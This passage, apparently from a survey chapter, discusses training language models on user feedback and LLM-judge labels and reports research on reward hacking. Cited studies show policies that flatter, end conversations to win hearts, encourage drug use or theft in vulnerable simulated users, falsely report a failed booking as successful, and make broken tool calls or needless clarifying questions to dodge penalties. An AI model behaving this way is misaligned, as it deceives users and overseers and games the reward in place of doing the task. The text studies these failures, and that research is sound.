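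| New answers written | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. The training setup would encourage such guessing. If a user asks for an essay and then complains that it is too long, the new answer is a short essay, but the training example contains only the original request, so the policy learns to write short essays for people who didn't ask for them.

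The complaint labels were also unreliable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints, and on hand-labelled conversations only about 30% of the messages it marked as negative were actually negative. That figure is rough, because the paper reports higher accuracy for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback than for the easier task of separating feedback from no feedback, which is impossible for the same set of predictions. Still, many of the "complaints" in the training data were probably ordinary follow-ups, which would make real complaints look less useful than they are.

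Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that automatic evaluation hides the benefit. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) rewrite each answer, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each rewrite resolved the complaint. In a separate test, the same model judged which of the two rewrites was better without seeing the complaint.

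| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints resolved without seeing them | 70% | 26% |
| Complaints resolved after seeing them | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the rewrite with the complaint resolved it | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that rewrite | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge preferred the other rewrite | 62.8% | 40.5% |

For the large model, the judge usually chose the answer that had failed to fix the problem. This could explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare their two kinds of new answer. The answers written with the complaint usually lost, and on WildChat they won only 9% of the time when the reward model saw just the original prompt.

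### Why the judge misses corrections

A judge that hasn't seen the complaint may be unable to infer what the user wanted. To rule this out, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also inserted errors into good answers to 500 hard questions. For example, they swapped cause and effect or deleted a crucial step. The judge could in principle detect these errors from the question and answer alone. When it compared each original answer with the altered version, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time.

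The judge did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways. When only the rewrite made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose that rewrite 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. Rewrites made without a complaint changed tone and formatting more, and the judge seems to have preferred these more polished versions.

When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's rewrites, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without seeing a complaint, but only 72.2% of the time if it needed one. A model that overlooks an error when writing may also overlook it when judging, so if this pattern holds generally, users' complaints are most valuable where synthetic labels are weakest.

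On real conversations, the rise from 70% to 89% shows that models can follow complaints, but not that the complaints were right, because a model that has read a complaint should be better at addressing it than one that hasn't. The percentages are also less reliable because a model decided which complaints were resolved. That model agreed well with human checks on the inserted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but much less on real conversations (0.24).

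Errors in that first step also distort the judge's results. Suppose that in 1,000 real cases both rewrites fix the problem 700 times, only the rewrite with the complaint does so 190 times, and neither does so 110 times. If the checking model is wrong about a random 10% of rewrites, it will count about 227 cases where only the rewrite with the complaint worked, about 73 of them mistakenly. It would be unfair to mark the judge wrong on those 73, because both rewrites worked or both failed. The 34% and 54% are therefore doubtful, and the 54.6% from the inserted errors is a better guide to how often judges miss a correction. Nobody knows whether people would do better, since the annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

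The judge's failures do not fully explain Liu and colleagues' results either. When their reward model was given the complaint as well as the prompt, the answers written with the complaint won far more often, but still only 44% of the time on WildChat and 48% on LMSYS, a similar collection of conversations.

The inserted errors also give some idea of how much is lost when a reward label records only that an answer was wrong. The researchers gave the small model complaints with different amounts of detail. Stating only that the answer was wrong raised the model's success rate by 10.3 percentage points, describing the problem raised it by 16.7, and explaining how to fix the error raised it by 31.6.

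### Complaints that express personal taste

Some complaints shouldn't change the answers that other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later explains that it should be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the complaints in their data as applicable to everyone who asks the same question, leaving the rest as matters of personal taste or circumstance. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

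Peng and colleagues found far fewer such complaints. They read about 1,000 answers, roughly half of them with negative feedback, and removed any where the complaint seemed to reflect personal preference. That left 948 for their test set, which means they removed only about one complaint in ten. The two teams asked different questions. A recipe with meat, for example, can be a poor answer for someone who wanted a vegan one but a good answer for most people. Peng and colleagues removed these complaints only from the test set, so WildReward's training data still contains them.

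If most of the people who bother to complain share a taste, the reward model will learn it as a general rule.

### Training on dissatisfaction directly

Some methods train the policy on complaints without a reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, started with 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which about 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. (This is a different Wang team from those behind HelpSteer3 and ImplicitRM.) DRIFT makes a preference pair from each complaint. The rejected answer is the one that drew the complaint, and the chosen answer is a new one from the current policy, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. DRIFT trains the policy on these pairs with DPO, then generates new answers and repeats the process.

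Two rounds of DRIFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version's from 55.1 to 58.3. SPIN, a rival method, reverses DRIFT's pairing by treating answers that pleased users as chosen and the policy's own answers as rejected. It lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%. After correcting for length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers account for much of the gain.

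The complaints may not have caused the improvement. The policy still reached 51.0 on WildBench when it wrote its new answers without being shown the complaint or the instruction to improve. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, which contains no user complaints. Perhaps the improvement came mainly from training the policy to favor its own new answers over those of older models. Repeating the experiment with rejected WildChat answers that nobody had complained about would help settle this.

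Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the words of the reply without turning them into a label at all. Their method calculates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the original answer was, first without the user's reply and then with the reply added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is

log(probability with the reply / probability without it).

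Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects that they wanted only one word. Given the objection, the model might lower the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05. The training signal is the log of the ratio between these probabilities, log 0.1 or about −2.3, so training makes "water" less likely after the original prompt. "YES" keeps its high probability, so training hardly changes it. A single reward for the whole answer could not distinguish between the two words.

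Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations without first sorting the replies into complaints and ordinary follow-ups. Most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. The method can also adapt a model to one person through continued conversation, which would make complaints about personal taste useful. The researchers tested this only with simulated users.

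## What happens when user signals become the reward

A thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion is some evidence of the quality of an answer the policy has already written. The signal becomes less reliable once the developer trains the policy to get more of it, because training favours anything that raises the signal, including answers that are no better for the user.

Suppose good answers get a thumbs-up 4% of the time and poor ones 1%, but flattering answers get one 6% of the time regardless of quality. A log of 10,000 answers contains 7,000 ordinary good ones, 2,800 ordinary poor ones and 200 flattering ones, half of them good. About 89% of the thumbs-up in this log go to good answers, so the signal looks trustworthy. But a policy trained to earn thumbs-up would get the most by making every answer flattering. If half of its answers were good, as with the flattering answers in the log, the thumbs-up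 rate would rise from 3.2% to 6% while the share of good answers fell from 71% to 50%. Raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent is called *reward hacking*.

Developers can train a reward model to predict live user signals, or they can use each user's reaction directly as the reward in policy training. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, and the developer can test it before it affects anyone. But the policy can exploit any errors in the model's predictions as well as flaws in the signal. Direct training avoids the prediction errors but not the flaws in the signal, and it requires users to try every new version of the policy, including the bad ones.

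### A reward model trained on hearts

Han and colleagues, who studied the heart emojis users gave to answers from Meta's chatbot, took the first approach. They trained their reward model on a million answers, 10% of which had received hearts. Given one later answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The training data contained no pairs, but this may not matter much. When Han and colleagues split Anthropic's helpfulness pairs into single answers labelled good or bad, a reward model trained on the single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs.

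They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, varying only the weight on the hearts reward. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both trained on annotators' comparisons. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the hearts reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
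| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase is less certain than the reported significance test suggests, because the test assumes that prompts are independent even though one person may send many.

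Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. The score gaps are easier to interpret. If every answer lost 0.25 points, the helpfulness reward model would predict that people prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. With a loss of 0.07 points, the prediction would be 52%.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the policy learned to end conversations itself. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

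The reward model had correctly predicted that these policies would get more hearts, so the main problem was the signal itself. The 0.95 correlation between its scores and live hearts did not reveal this problem, because Han and colleagues had measured it on earlier versions not trained to earn hearts.

Another Meta team had the opposite problem, in which the reward model's score rose but users' engagement did not. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team based its main reward on trained annotators' preferences because it found user signals too noisy. It used only two predicted user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and only to select answers for fine-tuning.

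The twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, according to the reward model, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized the policy to a point where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but the limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based mainly on one failure. The live tests also measure engagement, which doesn't show whether people benefited from chatting longer.

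### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor, feeds users' reactions directly into training. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

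0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The policy therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A reward based on the acceptance rate alone would train it to make suggestions only when acceptance was nearly certain. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes suggestions more probable if they earned a high reward and less probable if they earned a low one. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025, each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. An older approach, which GitHub Copilot appears to have used in 2022, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate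 model to hide suggestions that users are unlikely to accept.

According to the company, the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if traffic stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this approach with open-source tools. The developers modified an editor plugin to report a rejection if the user made another edit or let ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. They had too few users to train on, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the suggestions instead. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. The training method evidently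 works, but the small model may partly have learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3.1 rates highly, and programmers might not accept more of its suggestions.

### Composer

Cursor uses a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's servers convert these records into rewards. Each cycle covers billions of tokens, because the signal is noisy and small batches show no progress. Cursor then updates the model's weights, runs regression tests to check that the new version has not become significantly worse at things the old one could do, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data are on-policy.

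Cursor reports that in A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and does not say whether the first two measures were part of the reward. If they were, reward hacking could also have produced those improvements.

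Composer found ways to hack the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call never received a negative reward. Suppose a task had a 30% chance of success, and success earned 1 while failure earned −1. A genuine attempt would earn −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Training made failed attempts less probable but didn't penalise broken calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Tab's policy can also avoid a negative reward by making no suggestion, but in that case the user benefits.

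The second hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the reward could not penalise it for code it had not written. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise unnecessary ones, and the editing rate fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A policy that makes only safe edits would also have more of its edits kept, so this hack could have improved one of the measures Cursor reports.

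### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company does not say how the signals were weighted or give results with each change removed separately, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

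When rewards are mixed, changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the ratings reward scores it 0.5 above. If the ratings reward has weight *w*, flattery changes the total reward by 0.5*w* − 0.3. It lowers the total by 0.1 at a weight of 0.4 and raises it by 0.1 at a weight of 0.8. If the weight started at zero, two changes that each effectively added 0.4 would pass separate tests, but together they would make flattery raise the total reward. Training would then keep pushing the policy towards flattery.

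OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the tests were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user.

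By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, so the previous version had problems too.

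OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some users still wanted GPT-4o long afterwards and were protesting against its retirement, planned for February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o daily, but their attachment suggests that some approval of its style was sincere. A signal can therefore reflect what someone likes and still be a bad training target, if the developer has good reason to think that more of it would harm them.

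### Users whom a policy can manipulate

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour so widely that people noticed within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a policy could also learn to behave badly only towards users who would reward it for doing so. They simulated the users with language models, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. In each round, they collected positive and negative ratings of the policy's answers and trained the policy with KTO, which needs only individual answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to compare.

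A safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters learned within a few rounds to encourage users in a simulated therapy conversation to take drugs or steal, because some of them rated this positively. In another scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user didn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

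Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and still encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test might also miss the problem because it averages over all users.

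Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. They also described the vulnerable 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made those users easy to recognise, but they report that the result did not depend on this wording. The experiment shows what a policy can learn if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so.

### Safeguards for live rewards

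The most common safeguard is to mix user signals with other rewards. The developer can give the signal a low weight, as Han and colleagues did with the 0.1 version, which showed no obvious reward hacking. But when rewards are added together, a large enough gain in one can always offset a loss in another. An unnecessary goodbye can still raise the total reward if it attracts enough hearts to make up for the loss of helpfulness.

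Han and colleagues suggest a constraint to keep the model from trading helpfulness for hearts. It would reward hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, so a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward for them. They did not test this constraint, which would depend on the helpfulness reward model being right. An answer that was both useful and flattering would probably still pass.

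A developer can also apply constraints at release. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, its mental-health support chatbot, without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, the company tries one to three new prompts that clinicians have reviewed and rejects any that do worse on offline safety or sycophancy tests. It measures success mainly by how many users return the next day.

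Delayed outcomes can correct signals that users give too early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily. Waiting works well for code, because an edit that fails next week will probably not stay in the codebase. It works less well when the outcome is whether users return, since the sycophantic GPT-4o did better on daily return as well as on immediate approval.

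*SAGE* defends next-day return as a measure by citing evidence that people who engage more with Ash also improve more on a depression questionnaire. But they may engage more because they are recovering, which could make it easier to keep using an app. Even if engagement does help, the evidence comes from versions of Ash already in use, and the link might weaken once Slingshot AI selects prompts that bring people back.

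Regression tests can stop a bad release quickly, but only if someone has written a test for the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the standard tests that Williams and colleagues tried missed the targeted manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data made the benchmarks more misleading, because the policy's scores improved while it remained nearly as harmful in the therapy scenario, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

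Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings but led it to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

In a newer approach, researchers look for unexpected hacks during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, periodically have a language model read the policy's recent answers and write penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while training with the penalties continued for longer and raised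 those scores. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found. But they worked with preference reward models, not live user signals, and the method can penalise only behaviour that a language model recognises as bad.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a policy more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacks harder to hide. In a simulator, a successful hack just produces a higher score. Real users want their work done, so the researchers see each attempted hack as a bug report. Cursor's Federico Cassano describes another weakness of simulators in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says models can sometimes tell they are in a fake environment and try tricks there that they would not use in production.

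The GPT-4o update partly supports this argument, because users noticed within days what OpenAI's offline tests had missed. But the ratings had not revealed the problem. Users in the A/B tests liked the new version, and the objections came from public complaints after the full release. Composer's reward had also encouraged the unnecessary questions before the company found them by monitoring the editing rate.

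Users can report a hack only if they notice it and mind it. A programmer whose code won't run will usually do both. A traveller may give a chatbot a thumbs-up for a booking days before finding out that it doesn't exist, and someone who enjoys being flattered may never complain.

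## Judges, rules and converted scores

For almost any two answers, a developer can get a synthetic label within seconds by asking a language model, applying a rule or comparing existing scores, without relying on a user to notice and report a problem. These labels are cheap, but one bad prompt or rule can put the same mistake into thousands of pairs.

### How an LLM judge labels a pair

Anthropic drew attention to judge labels in 2022 with Constitutional AI. In the labelling step, as Lambert describes it in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a language model reads a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a principle from a written list, then chooses the answer that better fits the principle. With early models, developers checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next token. Anthropic also introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Constitutional AI's reward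 model learned harmlessness from the language model's labels but still learned helpfulness from human ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

Judges now more often explain their reasoning before they choose. The MT-Bench prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces, tells the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short comparison, and then answer A, B or tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers. The judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) get much more help, including nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, notes on the task and up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

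A rubric breaks the judgment into separate checks for each prompt. Lambert gives one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Under its hard rules, the response must list exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Under its softer principles, the response should be clear and use engaging language. Some rubrics give each check a weight and add up the points, which can defeat their purpose. If an essential fact is worth five points and each optional extra is worth one, a response that leaves out the fact can make up for it with five extras.

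A judge that has already read both answers may also invent criteria to justify the one it likes. To prevent this, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or not. The teacher then wrote the rubric from that list without seeing the full answers. A judge with 8 billion parameters trained on these examples averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the teacher agreed with the existing label. This removes some wrong labels, but also the pairs that the teacher misjudged, which could have taught the new judge the most.

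### Both orders, repeated votes and confidence

The order of the answers can change a judge's verdict, so developers often ask twice, swapping the order the second time. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which judges compare websites, does this for every pair. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose A 62% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.5, but the actual judge adds 0.8 to the score of whichever answer comes first. It chooses A 79% of the time when A comes first and 43% when A comes second. The average is 61%, close to the unbiased 62%.

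Alternatively, the developer can keep only the pairs with the same winner in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent, the position bonus cancels exactly, but the score gap doubles to 1.0 because an answer has to win twice, so A wins 73% of the remaining pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would rank the answers correctly but be overconfident.

Repeated votes average out random variation in a judge's choices, but they make a bias worse. The judge in the earlier example favours longer answers and picks a shorter answer only 36% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. The majority of five independent votes from this judge would pick the shorter answer 25% of the time.

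A developer can also keep the judge's confidence instead of rounding it to a win or loss. If the judge gives A a probability *q*, the loss becomes

loss = −q log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)),

which is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of *q*. A tie then becomes a label of 0.5. This preserves more information than a hard label, provided that the judge's confidence means something.

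### Measured biases

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a reviewer checked the work. The judges assessed the same pairs in both orders. The table gives the results for five of the judges, none newer than 2025.

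| Judge | First position won twice | Second position won twice | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Position bias mostly affects weaker judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, but the same position won twice in only about 3% of cases. In the other changed verdicts, it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while judge labels have low noise and high bias. But the average judge changes a third of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, which is too many to call its labels low in noise.

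Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people disappeared when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, and rose to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Length and content vary together in this data, so judges may partly be responding to something else that long answers share. A developer can isolate the effect of position by swapping the answers, since nothing else changes, but cannot isolate length this way. Comparing answers of similar length is a reasonable substitute.

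Family bias is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared each judge's choices with those of people and control judges on the same pairs. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge was biased towards the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest bias was GPT-5's towards answers from GPT-4. However, judges don't always favour other models from the same company. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but was biased against GPT-4's by 7.0.

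Familiarity may explain part of this bias. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, cite evidence that judges prefer text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes more surprising. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human-written ones. A judge that prefers predictable text would therefore mark down human writing even more than another model's.

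Combining judges from different companies did not help much in PRIMEAPE. The majority vote of the five best judges matched the annotator 68.2% of the time, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at 68.8%, and the vote of all twelve judges matched 63.7% of the time. The five best judges agreed with one another (κ = 0.46) more than with people (κ = 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed.

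In 57% of those unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Annotators called 95% of all safety comparisons ties, but some judges almost always named a winner. As a result, three judges had an accuracy of 6% on the safety of answers in Yoruba. When two answers are equally good, a judge's biases can easily decide the verdict, so a judge that rarely calls a tie may fill the training data with its biases.

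Reading the judge's explanation is a poor way to catch these errors. Mikhailov and colleagues took verdicts that disagreed with the annotator's and had people read the judge's explanations without seeing the answers. The explanation supported the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the annotator's in 2%. Since a single annotator labelled each pair, the judge's choice may have been reasonable in some of these cases.

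### Preference leakage

A judge can be biased towards one answer even when neither answer comes from its own model family. If one model writes the training data for a second model, called the student, the student picks up the first model's style, and a judge that favours that style may reward it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers also acted as judges, comparing the students in pairs on two benchmarks. For each student, the researchers calculated

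(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average covers the two judges whose students are competing. The preference leakage score is the mean for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
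|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama may not be neutral even though the scores are near zero, because the score would also be zero if both judges liked the same student's style equally.

Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related judges such as GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% with older related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

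In the version most relevant to preference data, the teachers only labelled pairs. The researchers first trained a student on human-written answers, then sampled two of its answers to each prompt, had a teacher choose between them and trained the student on the choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the teachers' own answers. A choice between two answers evidently carries less of the teacher's style than a full answer does. Still, a developer who uses the same judge to label training pairs and to evaluate the resulting policy may overestimate the improvement.

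Leakage is also hard to spot. When asked whether their own student had written a text, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written a text 82% of the time, so the styles were distinct. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge on pairs that people had labelled. They measured how much more often it wrongly favoured models trained on GPT-4's output than wrongly opposed them. This difference was 17.8 percentage points originally, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 7.3 after calibration with a held-out set.

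### Judges' tastes and online votes

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared what language models write when aiming for a given level of engagement with what attracts votes online. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, so that a question's popularity would not affect the ranking, and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. Four families of language models then wrote answers aimed at each level.

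When aiming for a higher level, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other model-written answers with a correlation of 0.95 with their intended level, but its correlation with real engagement was −0.07. Language models that ranked the real answers directly also did poorly, with correlations from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude.

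This is good evidence that models are bad at predicting votes, but votes are a questionable standard for a reward model. A joke can get more votes than a correct explanation, and early answers have more time to collect them. The models also wrote their answers to attract engagement, not to be as helpful as possible. Their emphasis on reasoning may therefore reflect a wrong prediction of what gets votes rather than a preference for worse answers.

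The study's human evaluation gives another reason for caution. A hundred people compared model-written answers with real ones to the same questions. They thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of comparisons, but were more inclined to like or endorse the model's answer in 60.4%. When Zhang and colleagues used a method that removes over-explained passages and rewrites them, the model's win rate rose to 67.4%, but with only about 130 comparisons for each version, the improvement could be due to chance.

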